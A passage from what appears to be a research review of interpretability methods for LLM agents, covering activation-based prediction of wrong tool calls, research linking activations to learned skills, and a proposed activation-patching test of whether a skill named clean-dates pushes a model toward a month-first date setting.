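Warnings about the wrong tool are weaker still. Wu and colleagues predicted wrong calls by flagging requests that were almost equally close to two tool vectors. This gave an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79, but each of the three models made only 10 to 19 errors. Predicting errors only from which lists of tools had example requests gave 0.72 to 0.75, and within those lists the activations scored only 0.51 to 0.63. Comparing the model's output probabilities for the full tool names scored higher, at 0.84 to 0.89, but took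 more computation.

These methods require access to activations, which customers of hosted models usually lack. The largest model in these studies had about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current agents. Most of the methods also cover one decision at a time, and it isn't clear that any of them would have caught the spreadsheet error. Running the conversion script was reasonable, but one argument, the month-first setting, was wrong. Wu and colleagues tried to control the value of an argument by steering and failed.

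### Learned skills

None of these studies explains why an agent chose a learned skill or how the skill influenced its next action. Their findings about tools may not apply directly to skills, because an agent may open the skills *clean-dates* and *monthly-summary* with the same file-reading tool. A method that identifies only the tool could not tell which skill the agent chose.

Some research connects activations with skills, but for other purposes. *The Router Within* (2026) describes a program that picks skills using signals from the agent's own model, without putting any skill descriptions in the context. *Emotion2Skill* (2026) uses activation patterns associated with emotions to guide skill selection. Both methods choose skills for an agent rather than explain the choices it makes from a list of descriptions. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) uses "skills" to mean patterns in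 the activations themselves, such as those for symbolic derivation, rather than entries in a library.

*PR-OPD* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a skill influences the model's behaviour. In simulated household tasks, it used linear probes to classify whether the skill in a model's context came from the current run or another one. Probes on middle-layer activations were right 79% of the time for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 65% for one with 3 billion. Probes on output probabilities were right about 51% of the time. A skill's text therefore affects the activations, but much of that effect may not consistently change what the model writes next.

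Activation patching could test this for *clean-dates*. A developer would run the London task once with the skill's text and once with neutral text of the same length, stopping each run just before the model writes the date setting. The developer would then copy the activations at that point from the first run into the second and check whether month-first becomes more likely. As a control, the developer would copy activations from a run with an unrelated skill. If the model already strongly favours month-first without *clean-dates*, the comparison would work better with a skill that recommends day-first.
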